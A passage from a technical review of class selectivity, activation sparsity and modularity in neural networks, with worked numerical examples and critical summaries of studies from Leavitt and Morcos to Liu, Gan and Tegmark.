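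When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once, the networks performed better if the remaining units were a mixture of selective and non-selective ones than if they were all of one kind. "Non-selective" is relative here, because they divided the units at the median selectivity score, which was about 0.90 in AlexNet. A unit that responds equally to 54 of the 1,000 categories and to no others has that score. They also used only the five images per category that the networks recognised best, so the balance might differ for harder images.

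### How redundancy misleads single-unit ablation

Duplicate units can mislead an experimenter because they protect a network from damage. Suppose two units both detect wheels, and the network recognises a car if either is active. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognise cars. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

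Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that different units represent some of the same features, and Amjad and colleagues note that removing two units together in that study often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Their own measurements suggest that redundancy increases with depth. Individual units carried more information about the class in later layers, but a layer as a whole can't contain more class information than the layer before it, so units in later layers probably share more of the same information.

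Removing units in groups reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. During training, the remaining units adapted to the ones that are later removed. Ablation therefore can't show whether the network had to develop selective units or could have learned an equally good solution without them.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this question by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

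loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity within each convolutional layer first and then across layers, so that the wide later layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer because its units have to be class-selective. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ResNet18 reached an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% without the extra term. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12, about two thirds below its original level, but accuracy did not differ significantly from the original 51.6%. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts.

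On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity in ResNet20 did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. Average selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change of 2 points. A network similar to VGG16 lost about 1 point when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

Rewarding selectivity had a much worse effect. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet dropped significantly even at the smallest positive α tested, and fell to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy fell even more sharply. The network also developed many dead units, but these did not explain the loss, because a version of ReLU with a small slope for negative sums eliminated them without restoring accuracy. Sparse activation was not the cause either, since most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already fallen. The harm from class selectivity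 in these experiments is therefore not evidence against activation sparsity.

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading class information over combinations of units, without losing any of it. Suppose that one unit has an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another does the opposite. The network could replace them with one unit that gives 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and another that gives 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. Each unit's selectivity falls from 1 to 0.33. But the next layer can easily recover a pure cat signal, because subtracting half of the second activation from the first gives 1.5 for cats and 0 for dogs.

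Leavitt and Morcos checked for this first with canonical correlation analysis, which gives two representations a distance of zero if each is an invertible linear transformation of the other, as in the example. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18. This rules out a purely linear rearrangement but does not identify what changed. Leavitt and Morcos also searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity and not just moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity stayed about the same at every penalty strength, so class-selective directions survived there even though individual units had become less selective.

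### Selective units early in training

It is unclear why networks develop selective units if they can do without them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive stages of layers during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it dropped again in the first three stages but stayed high in the last.

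Ranadive and colleagues then removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the network's first and third stages, this did more damage in the early epochs than later, and the second stage showed the pattern less clearly. Even in the early epochs, however, removing random units did more damage than removing the most selective ones, except in the last stage, where selective units were more important throughout training.

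They also penalised selectivity in the first three stages, with α = −20. Accuracy fell considerably if the penalty applied from the start, but hardly changed if it began after one epoch or later. When they switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. They speculate that the network is nearly linear early in training, so later layers can use class signals from early layers as crude shortcuts. In support of this, they found that the representations of early and late layers were much more alike at the beginning of training.

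The experiment does not show conclusively that the network needs selective units in the first epoch. An untrained classifier with 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, and at α = −20 an average selectivity of 0.35 would add another 7. A penalty that large could disrupt early learning regardless of what it penalised. With α = −1, starting the penalty immediately rather than later made little difference. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not improve learning.

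### Class-specific gates

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, instead trained each filter in the last convolutional layer to serve one class or a few. Their method uses a table G of gates between 0 and 1, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class. Suppose the row for cats is (1, 0, 1) and the row for dogs is (0, 1, 1). The first filter then belongs to cats, the second to dogs, and both classes share the third. If a cat image produces activations of 4, 2 and 3, multiplying them by the cat row gives 4, 0 and 3.

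During training, images pass through the network in two ways. On the standard path, the activations go straight to the output layer. On the gated path, the network first multiplies them by the row of gates for the image's true class. The full loss is

loss = standard loss + λ₁ × gated loss + λ₂ × penalty on the gates.

The penalty applies only when the sum of all the gates exceeds a chosen limit, and it pushes the table towards few open gates. Gradient descent adjusts the gates along with the network's weights. In practice, training alternates between the two paths, with one epoch in three on the gated path for CIFAR-10. After training, the network uses only the standard path, so it doesn't need the correct class as input.

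The gated path alone would be too easy, since the pattern of open gates already reveals the class. But both paths use the same weights. Training on the gated path strengthens the connection from each filter to its own class, which causes errors on the standard path whenever the filter responds to another class. The network can do well on both paths if each filter barely responds to other classes.

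The effect on accuracy was small and varied between datasets:

| Data and network | Standard training | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Six animal classes from PASCAL VOC, ResNet152 | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 69.8% | 67.8% |

To measure class-specificity, Liang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each filter's activation and the presence of each class. They took the highest value for each filter and averaged these values over all filters. On CIFAR-10 this score rose from 0.11 to 0.16. The maximum for ten equally common classes is about 0.33 in the same units, so a typical filter was still far from detecting its class perfectly. The reported ImageNet scores of 0.55 and 0.63 can't be on the same scale, because the maximum for 1,000 equally common classes would be about 0.008.

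Liang and colleagues also tested whether the network needed these filters. When they removed those with a gate above 0.5 for aeroplanes, the network could no longer recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network could still recognise aeroplanes after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to them. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because they chose the ordinary network's filters by response rather than importance. Zhou and colleagues had shown that removing ten well-chosen units from an ordinary network can also severely impair its recognition of one class.

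One version of the gates used a fixed table that gave each class six filters of its own and left four for all classes to share. In this version, the weights of filters that responded most to different classes were about half as correlated as in an ordinary network. The gates also made individual filters more accurate at locating objects. For cats, the average overlap between the area a filter responded to and the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match.

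These measures show which class a filter is used for but not what it detects. A filter reserved for bedrooms might respond to beds, pillows or curtains. The bed unit that Zhou and colleagues found matters for both bedrooms and youth hostels, so it is easier to describe by its feature than by its class. Liang's gates can let classes share such a unit, but the table of gates would not show that the classes have beds in common.

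### Whether the two results conflict

A network that works well without class-selective units may also work well when trained to have them, so the two sets of results are compatible on that point. They seem to conflict on how training for selectivity affects accuracy. Both teams trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, and rewarding selectivity lowered its accuracy while the gates left it almost unchanged.

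Part of the explanation may be which layers were rewarded for selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos rewarded it in every convolutional layer, and Liang and colleagues only in the last one. The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so the layers just before it have to separate the classes even without a reward. This fits the finding that selectivity stays high in ResNet-50's last stage when it isn't rewarded. But depth can't be the full explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos found similar results when they rewarded selectivity only in the final three layers.

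The two methods also reward different things. The selectivity term rewards each unit for responding more to one class than to the others, even if many units favor the same class and no unit favors some of the others. The gates must support correct classification of every class, and they let similar classes share filters. Ranadive and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since strongly rewarding selectivity made a network's early predictions concentrate on fewer classes. A direct test would measure the selectivity index of a gated network and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained to the same index using the selectivity term.

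The evidence on how class specificity affects accuracy is also uneven. Leavitt and Morcos averaged over 20 networks, while Liang and colleagues report one accuracy figure per setting, so their gain of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of an improvement. Their loss of about 2 points on ImageNet suggests that class-specific filters may reduce accuracy more when there are many classes.

All these experiments, from 2018 to 2023, used image classifiers, most of them convolutional. Leavitt and Morcos review earlier work on language networks, which gave mixed results. In one study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another, removing a unit known for tracking the sentiment of a text had no clear effect. The results for image classifiers therefore may not hold for transformers, which also lack a short, fixed list of classes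 when they generate text.

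## Training methods that make activations sparse

When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded units for preferring one class, most units stayed active for most inputs. Methods for sparse activation instead limit how many units are active for one input, or how often each unit is active over many inputs. Most of them do this without regard to class. Four units with activations of (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1) can show how the common rules differ.

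### Thresholds and penalties

A threshold sets a unit's output to zero when its summed input is too small. In a ReLU unit the threshold is zero, and the bias shifts it. With a bias of −0.3, the unit outputs max(0, a − 0.3), where a is the sum of its weighted inputs. This is a soft threshold, because it also lowers the outputs that stay above zero by 0.3. It turns the example into (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0). A higher threshold makes the layer sparser. Units that output zero for an input get no gradient from it.

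An L1 penalty makes activation costly instead:

loss = task loss + λ Σ|aⱼ|.

A larger λ gives a sparser layer. The penalty pushes every active unit down with the same strength, λ, however large its activation, so weak activations reach zero while strong ones stay positive. The penalty is closely related to the soft threshold. Suppose a layer may replace each activation a by some h ≥ 0 to minimize ½(h − a)² + λh, where the first term penalizes the change and the second penalizes the activation. The minimum is at h = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ, so λ = 0.3 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0) again. A squared penalty of ½λh² would give h = a/(1 + λ), which shrinks the weakest activation from 0.1 to 0.08 but never to zero.

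An L1 penalty gives a silent ReLU unit no gradient. A network can also lower the penalty without becoming sparser. If it divides a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplies its outgoing weights by ten, the output stays the same but that unit's penalty falls to a tenth. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each unit's weight vector. Bricken trained networks with an L1 penalty to reconstruct small photographs. The networks became sparse with or without fixed-length weights, but their units learned to detect edges and textures only with them.

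Another penalty acts on each unit's average activity. It suits sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The designer chooses a target ρ, such as 0.05, and the penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare it with each unit's mean activation m over the training examples:

β Σ [ρ log(ρ/mⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − mⱼ))].

The target ρ controls the sparsity, and β controls how strictly training enforces it. The penalty is zero when a unit's mean activation m equals ρ and grows as m moves away from ρ in either direction. With ρ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, a unit with a mean of 0.2 adds 0.09 and a unit with a mean of 0.001 adds 0.15, before multiplying by β. Since a nearly silent sigmoid unit still has a small slope, the penalty can push it back towards the target, which an L1 penalty can't do. The penalty has no effect on a ReLU unit that is silent for every example,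 because the unit's slope is zero.

### Selecting the strongest units

Top-k activation keeps the k largest activations in a layer unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the example becomes (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0), whereas the soft threshold kept three units and lowered each of them.

Shrinking and selecting also respond differently to changes in input strength. If all four activations halve, as they might for a fainter image, the soft threshold gives (0.15, 0.05, 0, 0), while top-2 keeps the same two units and gives (0.45, 0.35, 0, 0). With a threshold, the number of active units depends on the strength of the input, and a blank image may activate none. Top-k activates k units whenever at least k are positive, even if none of them matches the input well. It also sets the next-largest activation to zero, even if it is almost equal to the smallest one kept.

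Bricken combined the two ideas by subtracting the (k+1)th activation from the winners. In the example, subtracting 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0). A unit that barely wins then outputs nearly zero, so the output doesn't jump when one unit overtakes another. In a class-incremental test on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 units and k = 10, final accuracy was 63% with the subtraction and 38% when the layer kept the winners unchanged.

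Winner-take-all can also operate within small groups of units, as in Sacouto and Wichert's image encoder. If the example's units form two pairs and the stronger unit of each pair wins, the output is (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). The second unit is silent, although it was more active than the third, because the first unit in its pair was stronger. Larger groups make the layer sparser. With one winner in each group of ten, at most 10% of the layer is active.

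| Rule | Output for (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1) | Setting that controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold of 0.3 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0) | Threshold |
| Top-2 | (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0) | k |
| Top-2, minus the third activation | (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0) | k |
| One winner per pair | (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0) | Group size |

In the plain versions of top-k and winner-take-all, only the winning units' weights receive a gradient, so an input does not change a losing unit's weights even if that unit's activation was high.

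### Noise during training

Adding random noise to training inputs can make activations sparse without a sparsity penalty or competition between units. Bricken trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units to reconstruct clean images from copies with added Gaussian noise. The more noise he added, the fewer units were active for each input.

The shape of ReLU explains much of this. Suppose the noise in a unit's summed input has a standard deviation of 1. If the sum without noise is 2, nearly all the noise passes through, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.98. If the sum without noise is −2, ReLU blocks nearly all the noise, and the output's standard deviation is only 0.08. A unit that isn't needed for an input therefore does the least harm when its sum is well below zero. Needed units should have sums well above zero, because noise near the threshold also shifts the average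 output. Noise raises the average output from 0 to 0.40 when the sum without noise is zero, but by less than 0.01 when that sum is 2.

The third effect Bricken derives is that training favours units that specialise in distinct features, because units with different incoming weights pick up different combinations of the noise. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise along with the signal. In his networks the biases became negative and settled near a common value, which left a similar number of units active for every input, much as top-k does. The amount of noise controls this number. Noise also occasionally lifts a unit that is just below its threshold above it, so the unit still gets some gradient.

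The sparsity often remained after he removed the noise. In a network that classified CIFAR-10 images from precomputed features, the share of active units fell from 66% without noise training to 45% after training with moderate noise, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. He also trained small language models with three transformer blocks, adding noise before each feed-forward layer. With a fairly high noise level, the share of active units fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. Performance did not change significantly, except at the highest noise level he tried.

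Noise injection failed in AlexNet, where validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 82% to about 62% and did not recover when the noise stopped. In a three-layer network, injecting noise deeper in the network led the preceding layers to develop very large weights and biases, which made the noise negligible by comparison. Noise also fails to produce sparsity with sigmoid units, because they are insensitive to noise both when fully on and when off.

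### Dead units

With ReLU or top-k, a unit that is inactive for every input receives no gradient, so it stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers reactivate it. Top-k easily produces these dead units because some units start with random weights that fit the data better than others. It selects those units, training improves their fit further, and the remaining units are never selected.

Dead units make a layer look sparser than it is. A layer of 1,000 units in which 900 are dead and 100 are always active has an activation sparsity of 90%, but it works like a dense layer of 100 units. Measuring sparsity among live units only corrects for this. If 95% of all activations are zero and 30% of units are dead, about 93% of the live units' activations are zero.

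Penalties produce dead units too. *Fundamental Limits* compared an L1 penalty with top-k on two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes. It describes the L1 penalty as preserving the gradient to all units.

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports that 90.6% of the 8,192 units died under an L1 penalty on the Shapes3D dataset, and only 86 became specialised, compared with 328 under top-k. On dSprites, 41.7% died under L1 and 34.4% under top-k. These results do not show that L1 is worse at equal sparsity, because L1 silenced more than 99% of activations and top-k only 90%. On Shapes3D, L1 left about 770 live units, of which roughly 5% were active for an average input.

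In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the recommended L1 penalty left more than 30% of feed-forward units inactive without an evident effect on performance, and stronger penalties left more inactive. Sparsity stabilized after about 1,000 training steps. A unit counted as inactive at a given step if it did not activate on any of that step's roughly one million tokens, so the count may include units that detect something very rare.

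Designers have several general remedies:

- Boosting raises the scores of rarely used units when they compete. If the third unit in the example has seldom won, doubling its score from 0.4 to 0.8 lets it beat the second unit, and it then gets a gradient. The cost is that a less suitable unit sometimes wins.
- An auxiliary loss gives silent units a task of their own. In a network that reconstructs its input, for example, dead units can learn to predict the part that the active units failed to reconstruct. Other auxiliary losses penalise uneven use of the units.
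- A gradual reduction of k starts with every unit active, so that all of them can adapt to the data before the competition begins. With 1,000 units, a target of 10 and a reduction over 100 epochs, k is still 505 after 50 epochs.

In Bricken's class-incremental test, accuracy was 63% with the gradual reduction and 35% without it. The reduction worked only when the layer's inputs stayed fixed. When he trained the sparse layers along with the rest of a convolutional network, many units died, probably because the inputs kept changing after the competition had begun. Some optimisers also kill units by updating them from outdated gradients, a problem Bricken and colleagues call stale momentum.

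### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) can produce sparse, class-specific groups of units. It is an alternative to backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, which carries error information backwards from the output through every layer. Forward-Forward instead trains each layer on its own objective.

For classification, the algorithm writes a label into a corner of each image. An image with its correct label is a positive example, and an image with a wrong label is a negative one. Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the layer's "goodness" G as the sum of its squared activations. The layer converts this into a probability that the example is positive,

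p = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − G)),

where θ is a threshold. With θ = 2, a goodness of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 and a goodness of 0.5 gives 0.18. Training raises G for positive examples and lowers it for negative ones, until the layer is highly active for the former and nearly silent for the latter. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest goodness.

*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) describes the forward-forward algorithm as training a series of networks with one hidden layer each, whose outgoing weights are fixed and equal. Each layer can therefore update its weights without information from later layers. It rescales its activations to length 1 before passing them on, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). Without this step, the next layer could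 get the answer from the overall level of activity and would not need to learn new features.

The objective favours specialised units for two reasons. First, it squares activations, which rewards concentrated activity. One unit with an activation of 2 adds 4 to the goodness, while two units with activations of 1 add only 2 in total. Second, each image appears with both correct and wrong labels, which favours class-specific units. A unit that responds only to the image is equally active in both cases and can't help to separate them. A ReLU unit that adds 1 for the shape of a 3, adds 1 for the label "3" and has a bias of −1 is active only when both are present, so it is inactive for correctly labelled examples of the other nine digits.

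Tosato et al. (2025), in *Emergent Representations in Networks Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm*, found that images of one category activated a small, category-specific set of units, which they call an ensemble. This pattern doesn't typically appear under standard backpropagation, but it can appear when backpropagation trains a network on the Forward-Forward objective, so the objective seems to matter more than the absence of a backward pass. These measurements can mislead if the test images carry their correct labels, because a unit that detects only the label will also look category-specific.

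Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, tried to explain the sparsity mathematically. He uses a measure that compares the sum of n activations with the square root of the sum of their squares:

S = (√n − Σh / √Σh²) / (√n − 1).

The sparsity measure is 0 when all activations are equal and 1 when only one unit is active. In the four-unit example, it rises from 0.27 to 0.49 after the soft threshold and to 0.60 after top-2.

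A gradient step that lowers the goodness of a batch reduces each example's active units by a small fraction of the activity that similar examples produce in those units. If that shared activity is spread more evenly across units than the example's own, the example's activations become sparser. For instance, subtracting 0.2 from activations of 3 and 1 leaves 2.8 and 0.8, which raises their ratio from 3 to 3.5. A step that raises goodness has the opposite effect, so the outcome depends on the balance between positive and negative examples. Yang derives a condition for that balance and finds that usually more than half the data points meet it.

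His theory does not explain why so many data points meet the condition. It also assumes a very wide layer and steps so small that no unit switches on or off, so it explains growing differences among active units but not how units become silent. Practical versions of the algorithm also limit specialisation. They use peer normalisation within a layer to prevent single units from becoming extremely active or inactive, according to *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025).

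Other versions assign units to classes from the start. Jaiswal and colleagues describe one in which each class has its own block of units, and the block's average activity is the score for that class. This version needs no negative examples, but its class-specific blocks come from the design, not from training.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, also give each class its own units, and claim that these become monosemantic, each representing one concept. They start from image vectors produced by CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Adding two vectors from the same class gives a positive example, and adding vectors from different classes gives a negative one. Each class has a separate three-layer network, with no penalty on activation. The negative examples contain vectors from other classes,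 and the objective rewards the units for detecting them. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' argument that the units never encounter other classes and so must learn distinctions within their own.

To test the claim, Tang and colleagues collected the 20 images that most strongly activated each unit and selected units whose images were similar to each other. A language model described the images and proposed a concept they shared. Two language models then checked each description for the concept and found it about 83% of the time. The test covered 430 selected units and used the same 20 images per unit to propose the concept and to check it. High scores show that the selected units' strongest images have something in common, but not that the units are inactive when the concept is absent or that ordinary units would score lower.

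Tang and colleagues also report that concepts become more abstract with depth, from eggnog in the first layer to fastening devices such as chains and padlocks in the second and watery backgrounds in the third, but they base this on inspecting examples. Networks they trained from scratch reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.9% for an earlier Forward-Forward method and 87.9% for backpropagation.

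### Sparsity in ordinary transformers

Transformer activations can become sparse without a penalty, competition or added noise. *BitSparse* (2026) tracked a language model with 162 million parameters that uses squared ReLU, which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU. About 50% of its feed-forward activations were zero at first, as expected if sums with random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, and this rose quickly to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that combines attention with other kinds of layer, the average was 92.7%, with at least 91.7% in each of 256 test batches.

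The activation function strongly affects how many activations are exactly zero. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had 94.8% zeros when trained with ReLU and 0.0002% when trained with SiLU, a smooth function that gives small negative outputs for negative inputs. Some of the zeros in the ReLU model came from dead units. Switching from SiLU to ReLU for a final period of training produced 80% zeros, but the model was not competitive. Randomly mixing the two functions before the switch produced 85–88% zeros and competitive performance.

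Szatkowski and colleagues found that pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models can all do without many of their activations, including ones that are not exactly zero. The product inside the feed-forward layer tolerated more sparsity than the layer's input did, and the tolerable level varied considerably between tasks. In larger models, the activations varied along fewer independent directions relative to the size of the layer, which suggests more redundancy.

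### What sparse activation does not guarantee

None of these rules determines what the active units represent. Under top-k, a layer with random weights has exactly k active units if enough sums are positive, and winner-take-all produces the same number of winners whether or not the groups have learned anything. Training can minimise an L1 penalty by making units inactive for every input. The penalty on average activity allows every unit to be active for the same 5% of inputs, or to have a constant activation of 0.05 and so carry no information. Training with noise favours features that stand out from the noise, which may have little to do with the classes.

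Suppose that ten of a layer's 100 units are active for each photograph of an animal. One network might have ten units for each of ten species, and another might have ten for each of ten backgrounds, such as grass, snow and water. Both are equally sparse for each input, and if species and backgrounds are equally common, each unit is also active equally often. Class selectivity would distinguish the two networks only if species did not tend to appear against particular backgrounds. If all the polar bears in the data stand on snow, the snow units will look like polar bear units until someone tests them on a polar bear against a different background.

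## What makes a group of units a module

If a network has ten units for each animal species, each set of ten looks like a module. But people use the word in at least three senses:

- Structure: the units have strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network.
- Function: the network needs the units for one sub-task but not for others.
- Use: the units respond to one kind of input, or a router selects them for it.

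A group of units can be a module in one sense but not in another. Suppose a network has two halves with no connections between them, and each half learns to recognise every species. The halves are structural modules, but they have the same function. If a router sends daytime photographs to one half and night-time photographs to the other, the network also uses the halves for different inputs. But if each half could handle all the photographs, the network wouldn't need a particular half for either kind. Conversely, the units that a network needs to recognise birds may be scattered among the other units and strongly connected to them.

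### A measure for each sense

To measure structure, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide a layer's inputs and outputs into k clusters and compute its clusterability:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

Suppose four inputs and four outputs are split into two clusters, each with two inputs and two outputs. If the eight weights within clusters are 1 and the eight weights between clusters are 0.5, C is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. If all the weights are equal, C is 0.5. In general, unstructured weights give a C of about 1/k for k clusters of equal size.

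Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use a related measure called the n-cut. For each cluster, they divide the total strength of the connections leaving it by the total strength of its units' connections, and add up the results. A connection inside the cluster counts twice in the second total, once for each unit it joins. In the example, each cluster has a leaving strength of 4 and a total strength of 12, so the n-cut is 4/12 + 4/12, or about 0.67. With equal weights it is 1. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

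Finding out what a group of units does requires intervening on the network. Golechha and colleagues switch off all clusters but one to see whether that cluster is sufficient for a task, and switch off only that cluster to see whether it is necessary. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) describes a finer method that looks for the individual weights used in a sub-task. Suppose a network can both add and multiply. The experimenter freezes its weights and trains a mask that keeps or deletes each one. Training rewards correct addition and penalises every weight that the mask keeps, so ideally only the weights needed for addition remain. The experimenter then inverts the mask, deleting the weights it had kept. If the network can still multiply but can no longer add, those weights were used only for addition.

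For use, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compute the mutual information between an image's class c and the module m that the network selects for it:

I = Σ p(c, m) log₂ [p(c, m) / (p(c) p(m))].

Suppose four superclasses, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and furniture, are equally common, and the network uses four modules equally often. If each superclass always goes to its own module, each of the four matching pairs has p(c, m) = 1/4, while p(c)p(m) is 1/16. The ratio is 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and the four terms of 1/4 × 2 add up to 2 bits. If the network picks modules at random, all sixteen pairs have p(c, m) = 1/16, so every logarithm is zero and the total is 0 bits. If 80% of each superclass goes to its own module and the rest spreads evenly over the other three, the total is 0.96 bits.

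High mutual information doesn't show that the classes in a module are related. Splitting 100 classes at random into four equal groups and always sending each group to its own module would also give 2 bits. High mutual information also doesn't show that the network needs the module, which only an ablation can test.

### Clusters in the weights of trained networks

Filan and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces structural modules. They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and used an algorithm to divide each network into 12 clusters. Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, not far below the 11 expected for 12 equal clusters chosen at random. Training lowered it in nearly every setting, and pruning 90% of the weights usually lowered it further.

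Any network with unequal weights can appear somewhat clustered, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which silences random units during training, were more clusterable than most of their shuffled copies, as were several large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. However, pruning small convolutional networks did not make them more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

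Even so, the clusters are far from separate. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that pruned networks are often more modular than all 320 of their shuffled copies but are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". When Golechha and colleagues divided an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters, about 40% of the squared weight ran between the clusters (C was about 0.6), compared with 50% for random clusters (C = 0.5).

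Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version, both digits belonged to the same class, and the network had to name that class. In the other, the digits were independent and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so the network could benefit from processing each half separately. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks trained on the independent digits were more clusterable, but their n-cut was no lower. This is modest evidence that a task with separable parts encourages separate clusters.

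Which units count as a module also depends on how a researcher groups them by function. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, compared clusters based on upstream information, which reflects the structure of the inputs, with clusters based on downstream information, which reflects the structure of the outputs. The two sets of clusters had little in common. Two units may respond to similar images but affect different outputs.

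### Structure without specialised function

Golechha and colleagues went further and trained networks to have separate clusters, by minimising

loss = task loss − λC.

The units of each layer were assigned in advance to four equal blocks. The penalty produced the intended structure in a small transformer, whose components all became completely clusterable while it learned modular addition perfectly.

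The clusters did not become more specialised, though. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks of units in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialised in any category of question with or without the penalty, and the penalised model performed worse. In a penalised GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues left only one of a layer's four modules on at a time, and for 80% of the test samples no single module was enough. The ordinary GPT-2 did much better on this test.

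The penalty did have one benefit for interpretation. When Golechha and colleagues removed connections that contributed little to each CIFAR-10 class, the ordinary network kept 61% more parameters per class than the penalised one. The penalty acted on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so the loss of those connections alone can't explain the difference. Clusterable weights may therefore leave less to analyse, even if the clusters don't correspond to meaningful tasks.

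Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a similar gap in a setting that should favour specialisation. Their network had two recurrent modules of 25 units, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits, and which one depended on whether the two had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only that digit's parity, which takes one bit.

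Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. For this design, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. They measured specialisation by ablating modules, by comparing the modules' activity as one digit changed, and by training a separate network to read each digit from each module. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near 0.5. The arithmetic suggests why. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 connections in each direction, far more than a module needs to send one bit.

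Specialisation grew when resources were scarce. When the modules received separate inputs, it depended most on the number of connections between them. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. Specialisation was weak if the two digits tended to be the same, because one digit then helped to predict the other. Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. In densely connected modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information, so a module's function can depend on when the experimenter measures it.

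Groups of units can also take on different functions before their connections separate. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes this in recurrent networks trained with a penalty on the information that two groups of units share. Without the penalty, units responded to mixtures of variables even when the task had two independent parts.

### Brain-inspired modular training

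Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, let training decide where the modules are. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position in space and makes long connections expensive, as they are in a brain. For a weight w between units in adjacent layers, the penalty is proportional to

d|w|, where d = A × (horizontal distance) + y.

Here y is the distance between the layers, and A sets how much horizontal distance adds to a connection's length. With A = 2, y = 0.1 and horizontal positions from 0 to 1, a connection to the unit directly opposite has a length of 0.1, while one across the full width has a length of 2.1. The same weight therefore incurs 21 times the penalty on the longer connection.

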